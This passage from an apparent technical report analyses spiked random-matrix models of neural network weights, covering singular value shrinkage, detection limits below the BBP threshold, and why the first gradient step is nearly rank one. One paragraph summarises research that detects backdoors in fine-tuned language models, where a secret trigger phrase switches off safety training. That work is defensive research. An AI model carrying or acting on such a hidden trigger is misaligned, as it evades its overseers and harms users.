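| Keep it unchanged | 2.5 | 2.75 |
| Undo the inflation | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| Keep only the signal part | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Subtract the bulk edge | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| Discard it | 0 | 4.00 |

The best size depends on the norm used to measure the error. For a square matrix, the best size under the operator norm is θ, and the error then has norm 1 for any spike above the threshold. Under the nuclear norm, which sums the singular values of the error, the best size for a square matrix is θ − 2/θ, so the rule discards spikes weaker than √2. Gavish and Donoho also gave θ as the operator-norm answer for rectangular matrices, but *Optimal singular value shrinkage for operator norm loss* (2020) proves that θ is too large unless the matrix is square. With γ = 1/4 and θ = 1, the optimal size under the operator norm is 0.79.

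Many practitioners use a cruder rule that keeps every singular value above some cutoff unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, found that the best cutoff for square matrices is about 2.31, well above the bulk edge at 2. An outlier between 2 and 2.31 comes from a real spike of strength between 1 and √3, but its singular vectors are so far from the spike's that keeping it at full size adds more error than dropping it. In the worst case, the squared error per spike is 3 for this rule, 6 for subtracting the edge from every singular value, and 2 for the optimal shrinkage.

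Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022), in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, tried this kind of correction on image classifiers trained with some labels shuffled, so that the networks learned errors along with the real pattern. They modelled each weight matrix as a low-rank part plus noise, estimated the noise level by fitting a Marchenko–Pastur curve to the bulk, shifted the large singular values down by the inverse formula, and set the small ones to zero. This filtering raised test accuracy by about 1 percentage point with 20 per cent of labels shuffled, and by up to 6 points with more label noise. Shifting the large values and zeroing the small ones worked better than zeroing alone.

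The gains disappeared for networks trained long after they had fitted every training label, and for vgg19, a large pretrained network. Staats and colleagues suggest that information and noise had mixed across the spectrum in the overfitted networks. They could not check the recovered strengths directly, because the true low-rank part of a trained layer is unknown. Better accuracy is consistent with the inflation formula, but the filter could also help simply by making the layers smaller.

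### What remains detectable below the threshold

A spike below the threshold leaves the top singular value and its vectors unchanged in the limit, but another test on the matrix might still find it. Perry, Wein and colleagues (2018) study this question in *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I*, mainly for symmetric matrices, where the threshold is also 1. They distinguish detection (deciding almost without error whether there is a spike) from recovery (finding a direction that has nonzero overlap with the spike).

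For Gaussian noise, no test reliably detects a spike below the threshold if the spike's direction is uniformly random or its entries are random signs. The proof uses the ratio of each possible matrix's probability with the spike to its probability without it. If the average squared ratio stays bounded as the matrix grows, no test can reliably separate the two cases. This average depends only on θ and on how strongly two independently drawn spike directions align, and random directions align very little.

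Unreliable tests still do somewhat better than guessing. El Alaoui and Jordan (2018), in *Detection limits in the high-dimensional spiked rectangular model*, calculate the best possible performance for rectangular Gaussian matrices whose spike has random signs on both sides. Adding the rate of false alarms to the rate of missed spikes gives, in this report's scaling,

erfc(¼ · √(−log(1 − θ⁴/γ))),

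where erfc is the complementary error function. Guessing gives 1. For a square matrix, the best test gives 0.93 at θ = 0.5 and 0.71 at θ = 0.9, so even in the second case it is wrong about 36 per cent of the time. It cannot rely on a few top singular values, which carry too little of the information. Jung, Chung and Lee (2023), in *Detection problems in the spiked matrix models*, construct a test from sums over the whole spectrum, and also an algorithm that estimates the number of spikes.

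A spike is easier to detect when few of its entries are nonzero. Perry and colleagues report that, when fewer than about 5 per cent are nonzero, an exhaustive search over possible spikes detects some spikes below the threshold. No fast algorithm is known to do this, and researchers have conjectured that none exists. The search has to use the matrix's individual entries, because in Gaussian noise no test based only on the eigenvalues works below the threshold, whatever the spike's direction.

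The other change is non-Gaussian noise. If the noise has a smooth density p, Perry and colleagues apply the function −p′/p to every rescaled entry before computing the top eigenvalue. This lowers the threshold from 1 to 1/√F, where F is the Fisher information of the noise. F is 1 for Gaussian noise of variance 1 and greater than 1 for every other smooth density with that variance. The reason the threshold falls is clearest when the noise takes only the values +1 and −1, because any small deviation from them must come from the spike.

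Uniform starting weights also make a weak update easier to recover than Gaussian weights do. In a 1000 by 1000 matrix, they lie between −0.0548 and 0.0548. A spike of strength 0.5 with entries of equal size shifts each weight by only 0.0005 and produces no outlier, but it pushes about 4,600 of the million weights outside this range. Each of these weights gives the sign of one product uᵢvⱼ, and together they determine nearly all the signs of u and v, up to a common flip.

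### With the starting weights in hand

These limits don't apply to someone who also has W₀. Subtracting W₀ from W gives ΔW exactly, without inflation or rotation, even if the update is too weak to produce an outlier. The BBP transition therefore limits only what can be inferred from the spectrum of W. ΔW still contains sampling noise from the finite number of training examples.

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses this subtraction to look for hidden behaviours in fine-tuned language models. The method takes the top 20 singular vectors of the weight difference in two matrices per layer, and flags an input if its activations align unusually strongly with one of them. Some of the test models had backdoors, meaning that a secret trigger phrase switched off the safety training. Across nine set-ups, the method flagged 93 to 100 per cent of responses to triggered prompts and fewer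 than 1 per cent of ordinary inputs.

Zhong and Raghunathan also tried the singular vectors of the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the original weights. On a set of backdoored models for which subtraction had given perfect detection, the results ranged from perfect to nearly random. They suspect that noise left over from initialisation caused the drop, which would fit the spiked model. But a pretrained model's original weights also contain learned structure with large singular values, so a new direction can be hard to find because older ones rank above it.

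Related work compares the singular vectors before and after fine-tuning instead of subtracting the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by adding a low-rank matrix, which is a sum of a few spikes, to its pretrained weights. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) finds that LoRA-tuned matrices have "intruder dimensions", top singular vectors that have a low cosine similarity with every singular vector of the original matrix. Adding orthogonal vectors to the pretrained weights reproduces the effect well. Full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights freely, almost never produces intruders among the top ten singular vectors.

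*The Intruder Threshold* (2026) studies how strong an update must be before an intruder appears. Like the determinant condition, its equation reduces the large matrix to a small one and does not assume that the original weights are random. The equation was accurate to about one part in a thousand on real pretrained weights. The Gaussian formulas for the threshold and the overlaps do assume random original weights, so they are much more reliable for a first step from random weights than for fine-tuning.

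## Why is the first gradient nearly a single direction?

The first update to a random weight matrix is a sum of n outer products, one for each training example, but nearly all of its operator norm comes from a single outer product, aβᵀ. The vector a holds the network's output weights, and β is the average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The slope σ′(h) is the only factor in each example's contribution that depends on both the neuron and the example. If all the slopes were equal, the sum would be exactly a multiple of aβᵀ. They aren't equal, but their differences behave like noise and mostly cancel.

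### The derivation

Ba and colleagues take standard Gaussian inputs, the squared-error loss and a network with output

f(x) = aᵀσ(Wx)/√N,

where the entries of a are random with variance 1/N, so a has length about 1. Compared with the network introduced at the start, this one has an extra factor of 1/√N, and they multiply the learning rate by √N to compensate. The first update is then

ΔW = (η/n) · Σₖ (yₖ − f(xₖ)) · (a ⊙ σ′(W₀xₖ)) xₖᵀ,

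where yₖ is the label of example k and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

We can drop f(xₖ) because the network's initial output is small compared with the labels. The N terms aᵢσ(hᵢ) have random signs and their sum is of order 1, so the extra factor of 1/√N makes the output of order 1/√N. For a tanh network with 1000 neurons, the initial output is typically about 0.02, while the labels have size about 1.

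The other step is to split the slope into its mean and a remainder, σ′(h) = μ₁ + σ′⊥(h), where μ₁ is the average of σ′(z) over a standard Gaussian z. For tanh, μ₁ is 0.61 and the remainder has a standard deviation of 0.31. The constant μ₁ comes out of the sum, which leaves

ΔW ≈ ημ₁ aβᵀ + R, with β = Xᵀy/n,

where X is the n × d matrix of inputs, y is the list of labels, and R is the same sum with σ′⊥ in place of σ′.

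Ba and colleagues prove that, with probability close to 1, the exact gradient differs from its rank-one part by at most C log²n/√n times the gradient's operator norm. The proof assumes the proportional limit, a smooth σ with mean zero, and a nonzero μ₁. Since C is an unspecified constant, the bound shows how fast the error vanishes as n grows, but not how large it is in a particular network.

The leading term does not contain the starting weights W₀, which enter the gradient only through R and the small initial output. To a first approximation, the spike is therefore independent of the noise, as the outlier theorems require.

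### Small in operator norm, not entry by entry

Both parts of the update have the form (η/n) · diag(a) · S · diag(y) · X, where diag(a) is the matrix with a on its diagonal and S is an N × n matrix of slopes. For the leading term, every entry of S is μ₁, so S has operator norm μ₁√(Nn), which is of order n. For the remainder, the entries of S are the values σ′⊥(hᵢ) for each example, which are also of constant size but average to zero and have no common pattern. The operator norm of S is therefore only of order √n, as for a random matrix, which gives the factor of 1/√n in the bound.

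The two parts show no such gap in the Frobenius norm, which Ba and colleagues' bounds put at the same order for both. Suppose N = d = n = 1000, σ is tanh, and the labels are a noiseless linear function of the inputs with variance 1. The leading term then has a Frobenius norm of 0.86η and the remainder one of 0.31η, so the remainder moves a typical weight about a third as much as the spike does. But the remainder is spread over about 1000 directions. Its singular values have a root mean square of only 0.01η, and even the largest is a few hundredths of η.

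The first gradient update is nearly rank one in operator norm, the norm that matters for outliers, although its entries would not look like those of a rank-one matrix. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each entry separately, so they act on both the rank-one part and the remainder.

### What the two factors mean

All neurons move along the same input direction, β. Because of the factor a, neuron i moves towards β if its output weight is positive and away from β if it is negative, by an amount proportional to the weight's magnitude. The neurons' contributions to the change in output therefore have the same sign and add up.

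The factor β is an estimate of the teacher's linear part. Ba and colleagues write the teacher as

f*(x) = μ₀* + μ₁* (β*·x) + a nonlinear part,

where β* has length 1 and the nonlinear part is uncorrelated with every linear function of x. For Gaussian inputs, the average of yx is exactly μ₁*β*. The constant, the nonlinear part and any label noise don't shift this average, but they do add sampling noise. Each coordinate of β has a sampling variance of about E[y²]/n, and there are d coordinates, so

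‖β‖² ≈ μ₁*² + E[y²] · d/n.

Only the first term is signal. For a noiseless linear teacher, the squared cosine between β and β* is 0.5 when n = d and 0.8 when n = 4d. For the teacher ReLU(β*·x), it is 0.33 when n = d and 0.67 when n = 4d. Subtracting the mean from the labels would raise the 0.67 to 0.75, because the mean adds noise but no signal.

### Why the output must start small

The extra factor of 1/√N in the output is called mean-field scaling. Without it, in what theorists call neural tangent kernel (NTK) scaling, the initial output is as large as the labels. The gradient is still close to rank one, but the residual y − f(x) takes the place of the label. The average of β then becomes

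μ₁*β* − μ₁W₀ᵀa.

The second vector has length about μ₁ and does not depend on the teacher. It points opposite to the linear function that the untrained network computes. It also contains W₀, so the spike is no longer independent of the matrix it is added to.

Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025), in *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, measured this difference in ReLU networks trained on a noisy sigmoid of one input direction, averaging over 500 random draws. With mean-field scaling, the gradient's top input direction aligned well with both Xᵀy and the vector obtained by replacing y with the residuals. With NTK scaling, it aligned strongly only with the residual vector.

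There are other ways to remove the initial output. Moniri and Hassani use a loss based on the correlation between outputs and labels, whose gradient contains the labels but not the output. *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues, 2023) starts with pairs of identical neurons that have opposite output weights, which makes the output exactly zero. The same argument also works for losses other than squared error, such as the logistic loss, as Ba and colleagues note. With labels of ±1 and an output near zero, the logistic loss only replaces y by y/2 in the gradient.

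### When μ₁ or the teacher's linear part is zero

If σ is an even function, such as |h| or h² − 1, its slopes average to zero and the leading term vanishes. For σ(h) = (h² − 1)/2 the slope is h itself, and once we drop the initial output the update is exactly

ΔW = η · diag(a) · W₀ · M, with M = (1/n) · Σₖ yₖxₖxₖᵀ.

In the proportional limit, W₀ and M have operator norms of order 1 and the entries of a are of order 1/√N, so the update has an operator norm of order η/√N, up to logarithms. A learning rate of order 1 therefore produces no outlier. A learning rate √N times larger would have a visible effect, but for a linear teacher it would change the weights in many directions.

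When μ₁ is nonzero but the teacher has no linear part, the gradient is still nearly rank one, because that depends only on the slopes. But β is pure sampling noise, with squared length E[y²] · d/n. With a large enough learning rate, it still produces an outlier, whose input direction contains no information about the teacher. Random labels would also produce such an outlier. An outlier after one step therefore indicates a large update, but does not by itself show that the network has learned anything.

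Theorists classify teachers by their information exponent, a term that Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, introduced to describe how much data a network needs when it trains on one fresh example at a time. For a teacher g(β*·x), we expand g in Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another under a Gaussian:

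H₁(t) = t, H₂(t) = t² − 1, H₃(t) = t³ − 3t, …

The information exponent of a function is the index of the first nonzero coefficient after the constant in its Hermite expansion. It is 1 for tanh and ReLU, 2 for t², and 3 for t³ − 3t. It is also 1 for t³, because t³ = H₃ + 3H₁.

When the exponent is k, the expected update of a neuron with weights w contains β* multiplied by (w·β*)^(k−1). A random w has a component of only about 1/√d along β*, so this signal has size about d^(−(k−1)/2). The sampling noise from n examples has size about √(d/n), a bound that *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (2022) proves up to logarithms. One step therefore needs more than about dᵏ examples for the signal to exceed the noise. For d = 1000 and k = 2, that is about a million examples.

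Dandi and colleagues prove that this count is both necessary and sufficient for a single step. If n is smaller than dᵏ by any fixed power of d, only a vanishing share of each neuron's new weights lies in the teacher's directions. If n is of order dᵏ, one step is enough, provided the learning rate is large enough to amplify the weak signal and σ has a nonzero k-th Hermite coefficient. Training on one example at a time needs only about dᵏ⁻¹ examples but must process them in sequence, whereas a single large batch can be split across machines.

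With this much data, the gradient can contain more than one teacher direction. For a quadratic teacher, the expected update of a neuron is Hw, where H is the matrix of the quadratic form, so different neurons move in different directions. *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* first subtracts the constant and linear parts from the labels, because aβᵀ would otherwise dominate the gradient and hide these differences. Dandi and colleagues tested 40 neurons on teachers that add the same Hermite polynomial along two directions. The neurons learned both directions once the number of examples n reached d² for H₂ (262,144 for d = 512) and d³ for H₃ (about 2.1 million for d = 128).

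### Several outputs

A network with K outputs has K vectors of output weights and K sets of labels, so the leading term becomes

ημ₁ (a₁β₁ᵀ + … + a_Kβ_Kᵀ),

which has rank at most K. In a classifier with a softmax output, the K residuals for each example add up to zero. The β's therefore add up to zero too, and the rank is at most K − 1. A language model has one output for every token in its vocabulary, often more than the width of its layers, so for such a model this count puts no useful limit on the rank.

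*Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (Xu, Yaras and colleagues, 2026) finds the same K-direction structure under different assumptions. The starting weights are very small, so every h is close to zero. If σ is smooth, every slope is close to σ′(0), and the remainder is small entry by entry as well as in operator norm. This argument fails for ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero however small the weights are. In experiments with 32 inputs and 4 classes, the 24 middle singular directions of the first layer changed noticeably less during training with three smooth activations than with three ReLU-like ones.

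### Small batches

For a single example, the gradient's output direction is a ⊙ σ′(h) instead of a. With a few examples, n much smaller than d, the inputs are nearly perpendicular and we can work out the singular values directly. If the labels are ±1 and v is the variance of the slopes, the ratio of the second singular value to the first is

√(v / (nμ₁² + v)).

With 10 examples, this is 0.16 for tanh and 0.30 for ReLU, so even a batch that small gives a gradient with one dominant direction.

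That direction, however, loses most of its information about the teacher. With a noiseless linear teacher and n = d/10, the squared cosine between β and β* is 0.09. The spike also grows as n shrinks, because ‖β‖² contains the term E[y²] · d/n. A smaller batch can therefore produce a larger outlier that is less aligned with the teacher.

### Inputs with a dominant direction

So far the inputs have had equal variance in every direction, which real data rarely do. Sonthalia and colleagues replace them with

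x = x_B + n^ν · z · q,

where q is a fixed unit vector, z is a standard Gaussian number, and the exponent ν sets how much the inputs vary along q. The ordinary part x_B is Gaussian, and its k-th largest variance is k^(−α), so α = 0 means equal variances. Splitting both the input and the slope gives four terms:

| | Mean slope | Variation in slope |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary part x_B | Residue spike | Small remainder |
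| Part along q | Interpolant | Data spike |

The residue spike is the term derived above. Its output direction is a and its input direction is X_Bᵀr, where r is the vector of residuals and X_B contains the ordinary parts of the inputs. The data spike has input direction q, whatever the labels are. The interpolant combines the residue spike's output direction, a, with the data spike's input direction, q.

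When ν is below 1/4, the gradient is close to rank one, because the data spike is negligible and the other two terms share the direction a. Between 1/4 and 1/2, the data spike is no longer negligible and the gradient is close to rank two. From 1/2 upwards, it is close to rank one again, now along q. The theorems also require some technical conditions, mainly that the variances of x_B do not decay too quickly and that the data spike does not cancel by chance.

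The thresholds are easy to explain when α = 0. The data spike contains one factor of n^ν because the gradient is proportional to the input, and up to one more because the slopes depend on the component along q. A random neuron has about 1/√d of its weight along q, so the data spike is at most of order n^(2ν − 1/2), while the residue spike is of order 1. The two can match in size once ν reaches 1/4. At ν = 1/2, the inputs vary as much along q as in all other directions combined.

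Sonthalia and colleagues checked this with 750 examples, 1000 inputs and 1250 neurons, using NTK scaling and labels from a sum of a sigmoid, a tanh and a ReLU along three different directions. At this size, exponents ν of 1/8, 3/8 and 3/4 correspond to standard deviations along q of about 2, 12 and 143, compared with 1 in other directions. With ν = 1/8, a tanh network's gradient had one isolated singular value, from the residue spike. With ν = 3/8, Swish and Softplus networks had two. The starting weights in those two runs were also partly aligned with q, which should strengthen the data spike, so these runs don't cleanly test the case of fully random weights. With ν = 3/4, the gradient aligned with q, even when the weights depended on the data.

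With ReLU, the residue spike is smaller relative to the other terms because those terms grow. The spike itself is no smaller, since the mean slope is 1/2 for ReLU, Swish and Softplus. If the component along q dominates h, a ReLU neuron is on exactly when z and w·q have the same sign. The slope then differs from its mean by ½ · sign(z) · sign(w·q), which is a rank-one pattern across neurons and examples. The operator norm of this pattern is of order n, as large as that of the mean slope, so the variation no longer cancels.

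This formula requires 2ν > 1 − α. The experiment comparing ReLU with smooth activations used ν = 1/8 and α = 5/9, which do not meet this condition, yet the residue spike was still much weaker for ReLU. In a second experiment, which meets the condition with α = 8/9, adding Gaussian noise of variance 0.25 to each input coordinate made the residue spike reappear. The noise raises the total variance outside q from about 11 to about 261, so q no longer determines which neurons are on.

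Real data can fall on either side. For 1000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, Sonthalia and colleagues estimate ν at about 0.78, and the gradient aligned mainly with the data. For CIFAR-10 photographs that a pretrained network had converted into 512 features, they estimate 0.36, and the residue spike dominated. These estimates are rough because ν describes how the variance along q grows with n, which a single data set of fixed size cannot show. Still, the MNIST result means that an outlier after the first step can reflect the direction in which the images vary most, with little contribution from the labels.

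## What does one gradient step do to the weights, in numbers?

After one gradient step, the weights are close to W₀ + ημ₁aβᵀ, a Gaussian matrix plus a spike. Ba and colleagues work out the resulting spectrum for a learning rate η that stays constant while N, d and n grow in proportion. Since a has length about 1, the spike's strength is ημ₁‖β‖, or

θ = ημ₁ · √(μ₁*² + E[y²] · d/n).

If θ is greater than γ^(1/4), the largest singular value of W₁ converges to

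√((1 + θ²)(γ + θ²)) / θ,

as for any other spike in Gaussian noise. Its input direction v̂ has an overlap with the teacher's direction β* that converges to

(v̂ᵀβ*)² → (μ₁*² / ‖β‖²) · [1 − (γ + θ²) / (θ²(θ² + 1))].

If θ is smaller, the largest singular value converges to the bulk edge, 1 + √γ, and the overlap converges to zero. In both cases, the bulk stays where it was, and every singular value after the largest moves by an amount that vanishes in the limit. The result requires Gaussian inputs, but the teacher can be any function with a bounded slope. *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (Cui, Pesce and colleagues, 2024) builds on this result and models the trained network as random features with a spike.

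The proof starts by dropping the remainder, the part of the update beyond its rank-one term. Adding a matrix of operator norm ε changes each singular value by at most ε, so a vanishing remainder does not shift the outlier in the limit. It also does not rotate the outlier's singular vectors in the limit, as long as a gap separates the outlier from the bulk. This gap closes near the threshold, so in a finite network even a small remainder could rotate the vectors noticeably.

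### Two losses of alignment

The overlap with the teacher is a product of two factors. The first, μ₁*²/‖β‖², is the overlap between β and β*, and it is below 1 because of sampling noise. The second is the overlap between v̂ and β, which Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi had already calculated. It is below 1 because the random starting weights rotate the singular vector away from the gradient's direction.

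Ba and colleagues point out that the standard theorems don't directly give the overlap between v̂ and β*, because they cover only v̂'s overlap with the spike's own direction, β. The rest of v̂ is a random vector perpendicular to β. In d dimensions, a random unit vector has a component of only about 1/√d along β*, so the cosine between v̂ and β* is approximately the cosine between v̂ and β times the cosine between β and β*.

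Only the second loss occurs on the output side. The spike's output direction is the vector of output weights a, which is already part of the network, so it doesn't have to be estimated from data.

### A tanh network with a linear teacher

For a tanh network with as many neurons as inputs and a noiseless teacher y = β*ᵀx, μ₁ is about 0.606, and μ₁* and E[y²] are both 1. With four examples per input dimension, ‖β‖ is √1.25 and θ is 0.677η. For a square matrix, an outlier appears only when θ exceeds 1, so the learning rate η must be above about 1.48.

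| Learning rate η | Spike strength θ | Top singular value | Overlap of v̂ with β | Overlap of v̂ with β* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 2 (no outlier) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 2.09 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 2.03 | 2.52 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 3.39 | 3.68 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 6.77 | 6.92 | 0.98 | 0.78 |

At η = 3, the gradient's direction β is 27 degrees from the teacher, and the starting weights turn the singular vector by another 29 or 30 degrees. This second turn is in a random direction, nearly perpendicular to the first, so the singular vector ends up 39 degrees from the teacher, less than the sum of the two angles.

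These learning rates look large only because the network's output includes a factor of 1/√N. With 1000 neurons, η = 3 means multiplying the raw gradient by about 95.

In a network of that size, with 4000 examples, the outlier should fall at about 2.52 ± 0.05. If the spike's strength were fixed, the outlier's position would vary by only 0.03. The rest of the variation arises because the strength is also random, since the lengths of a and β each vary by about 2 per cent from one draw to the next.

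Making the network wider adds noise without strengthening the spike, since a has length about 1 at any width. With four times as many neurons as inputs, the same step at η = 3 gives an outlier at 3.18, slightly above the edge at 3, and the overlap with the teacher falls from 0.61 to 0.49.

### More data makes the outlier smaller

The next table keeps η at 3 and N = d, and varies the number of examples.

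| Examples per input dimension, n/d | θ | Top singular value | Overlap of β with β* | Overlap of v̂ with β | Overlap of v̂ with β* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 4.06 | 4.31 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 2.57 | 2.96 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 2.03 | 2.52 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.87 | 2.41 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Unlimited | 1.82 | 2.37 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The largest outlier in this table is the least aligned with the teacher because sampling noise lengthens β, as it does with small batches. More data improves the estimate but also shortens β, so the starting weights rotate the singular vector further. At η = 3, the better estimate outweighs the extra rotation throughout the table.

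A larger learning rate and more data therefore reduce different losses of overlap with the teacher. With n = 4d, no learning rate can raise the overlap above 0.8, and at η = 3, no amount of data can raise it above 0.70. Subtracting the starting weights from W₁ would remove the rotation but not the limit of 0.8.

At lower learning rates, more data can make the outlier disappear. With η = 1.6 and again N = d, the part of the spike along β* has strength ημ₁μ₁* = 0.97 for any number of examples, just below the threshold for an outlier. With n = d, sampling noise raises the total strength to 1.37, which produces an outlier at 2.10 whose overlap with the teacher is 0.23. With n = 4d, the overlap drops to 0.12. With unlimited data, there is no sampling noise and no outlier, although the update still moves the weights along β* by the same amount.

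This is an exception to a remark by Ba and colleagues, based on a numerical check, that the overlap is highest with unlimited data. For N = d, maximising their formula over n gives a best total strength of √2, so the overlap keeps rising with more data only if ημ₁μ₁* is at least √2. In this example, that requires a learning rate of at least 2.33.

### Label noise in the spike strength

The formula for θ at the start of this section uses E[y²], the average squared label, where the preprint by Ba and colleagues uses the average of f*(x)², which leaves out label noise. The noise should be included because it makes β longer. Ba and colleagues include the noise variance in their proof when they average quadratic expressions in β, but drop it when they substitute the definition of θ.

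Leaving out label noise can change these values. In the example with η = 3 and n = 4d, suppose the labels also contain noise of variance 1, equal to that of the signal. Then θ is 2.23, the outlier lies at 2.67, and the overlap with the teacher is 0.53. The preprint's definition would still give the noiseless values of 2.03, 2.52 and 0.61. If the labels were nearly all noise, it would predict almost no spike, even though the gradient would still have one dominant direction.

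The published version doesn't settle the matter, because Ba and colleagues left the theorem out of the main text of their NeurIPS paper. Their slides repeat the definition without noise, and the preprint's listing shows only the original version from May 2022. Replacing the average of f*(x)² with E[y²] fixes the problem, and the rest of the proof still holds.

### The simulation and a missing factor of two

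Ba and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a tanh network and the teacher ReLU(β*ᵀx). They use n = 4d, N = 2d, η = 2 and label noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The coordinates of β* all have the same magnitude, half negative and half positive, so alignment is easy to see in a plot of the singular vector's coordinates. In their histogram, the bulk follows the Marchenko–Pastur curve, and one value lies outside it, where the theory predicts.

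According to the theorem, however, these settings should not produce an outlier. For this teacher, μ₁* is 0.5 and E[y²] is 0.54, so θ is about 0.75, or 0.74 without the label noise. When N = 2d, an outlier appears only if θ exceeds 1.19, which would require a learning rate of about 3.2.

The most likely explanation is that the simulation used a gradient twice as large as the theorem's. The preprint's setup defines the loss as ½(f(x) − y)², but its abstract and the slides by Ba and colleagues leave out the ½. Without it, the gradient doubles and θ becomes 1.50, which puts the outlier at 2.48, a little above the edge at 2.41. The histogram's axis in the slides is labeled "Eigenvalues" and numbered up to 6, which would fit the squares of the outlier and edge values, 6.1 and 5.8.

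A second plot also fits a doubled gradient better than the theorem's gradient. It shows the overlap with the teacher for learning rates up to about 3, with N = 2d, a tanh teacher, and between one and eight examples per input dimension. With the theorem's gradient, the overlap at η = 3 would fall from 0.24 for n = d to zero for n = 8d, but Ba and colleagues report that more data increased the overlap. With a doubled gradient, it would rise from 0.43 to 0.70, which is consistent with their description.

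If this explanation is right, the theorem is unaffected and the simulations still support its form, but reproducing the histogram with the ½ in the loss requires η = 4 instead of 2.

### Constant and growing learning rates

Everything so far assumes that η stays constant as the network grows. Ba and colleagues also study a much larger learning rate, of order √N. The update is of the same order as W₀ in operator norm when η is constant, and in Frobenius norm when η is of order √N.

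This is because the spike's operator and Frobenius norms both equal θ, which is proportional to η, while W₀ has operator norm 1 + √γ and Frobenius norm about √N.

The table compares the two for the linear teacher, with N = d = 1000 and n = 4000. The larger learning rate is √1000, or 31.6. The update values include only the rank-one part.

| | W₀ | Update with η = 3 | Update with η = 31.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
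| Operator norm | 2.0 | 2.0 | 21 |
| Frobenius norm | 31.6 | 2.0 | 21 |
| Typical entry | 0.032 | 0.002 | 0.021 |
| Typical contribution to a neuron's h | 1 | 0.06 | 0.68 |

The last row gives the change in each neuron's h on a new input, relative to its usual size. At η = 3, the change is about 6 per cent, even though the spectrum has a clear outlier. In a network with 100,000 neurons and the same ratios, the outlier would be in the same place, but the change would be only 0.6 per cent. With η = √N, the change is about 68 per cent at any width. Ba and colleagues compare this scaling to the maximal update parameterization, a rule for scaling learning rates with width so that every hidden feature changes substantially.

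These two choices are the ends of the useful range. If η shrinks as the network grows, the update's operator norm vanishes and the outlier eventually disappears. If η grows faster than √N, the update becomes much larger than the starting weights and h grows without limit. In between, for example at η = N^(1/4), the outlier moves further from the bulk as N grows, while each neuron changes less.

At η = 31.6, the starting weights barely rotate v̂ away from β. The formula gives an overlap of 0.998 between v̂ and β, and therefore 0.80 between v̂ and the teacher. The sampling noise in β remains, because a larger step amplifies it along with the signal.

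The theorem does not cover this case, and its claim about the bulk may not hold. The remainder's operator norm is smaller than the spike's by a factor of about √n, up to logarithms. This norm vanishes as the network grows if η is constant, but it might not if η is of order √N. In the 1000 by 1000 example, the remainder's norm would be several tenths, while that of W₀ is 2, so the step could change the bulk as well as add an outlier.

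## What does the outlier let the network learn?

With a constant learning rate, one gradient step helps the network fit only the linear part of the teacher. If the learning rate grows with the network's size, the single direction that the step adds to the weights produces several directions in the features, and the network starts to fit nonlinear functions of the inputs.

To measure how much a gradient step helps, Ba and colleagues (2022) take one step on the first layer, discard the random second-layer weights and fit new ones by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty λ on the squared weights. They then compare the error on new inputs with the error of the same procedure without the step. They fit the second layer on n fresh examples because W₁ depends on the first batch, and reusing that batch would make the analysis much harder. Later papers on this problem also use separate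 examples for the two layers. This resembles pretraining a network on one data set and fitting its last layer on another, whereas in ordinary training both layers learn from the same examples. These papers also assume Gaussian inputs, which excludes data like the MNIST images.

### Random features are nearly linear

Let X̃ hold the n fresh inputs, one per row. The feature matrix is F = σ(X̃Wᵀ), with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. Before training, we can split each entry into a linear and a curved part,

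σ(h) = μ₁h + σ⊥(h),

where σ⊥(h) is uncorrelated with h. For tanh, μ₁ is 0.61 and the curved part has a standard deviation μ₂ of only 0.17.

The weight vectors of two neurons are nearly perpendicular, so their values of h have a correlation of only about 1/√d. Their curved parts are correlated even less, because the k-th Hermite component of σ contributes the k-th power of this correlation. If σ is odd, like tanh, the curved part starts at k = 3, and its correlations are of order d^(−3/2). Even with N² pairs of neurons, correlations this small have no effect in the limit. The curved parts therefore act like independent noise:

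σ(Wx) ≈ μ₁Wx + μ₂z,

where z is a standard Gaussian vector unrelated to x. This property is called Gaussian equivalence. Ridge regression has the same limiting error on either side of the approximation, which Hu and Lu proved for random weights in 2020.

A model whose features are a linear function of x plus noise cannot fit the nonlinear part of the teacher, so its error is at least the variance of that part, which is the error of the best linear predictor. For the teacher tanh(β*·x), this minimum error is 0.027, out of a total variance of 0.39. For a ReLU teacher with its mean removed, it is 0.091 out of 0.34. Ba and colleagues combine earlier results to show that the same lower bound holds for a wide range of kernel methods, including the neural tangent kernel, as long as the number of examples grows only in proportion to d.

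### What a constant learning rate adds

One step adds ημ₁aᵢβ to the weights of neuron i. For a constant η, this changes the inner product of two neurons' weights by an amount of order 1/N, much less than the existing inner product, which is of order 1/√d. The weight vectors stay nearly perpendicular, and Ba and colleagues prove that Gaussian equivalence still holds for odd σ, with W₁ in place of W₀. So with a constant learning rate, the network cannot beat the best linear predictor, however far the outlier is from the bulk.

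The step improves on random features. The error falls by a positive amount for every ratio of n, N and d, provided that η, μ₁ and μ₁* are all nonzero. This result has no threshold. In the tanh example, a learning rate of 1 lowers the error even though it produces no outlier, because ridge regression also uses the labels, which carry information about how to combine the neurons.

When n is much larger than d, the gain grows with η. The gain disappears when N is much larger than d, probably because random features already do better at that width. In simulations with 512 inputs, averaged over 50 runs, the errors matched the predicted curves.

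### From the weights to the kernel matrix

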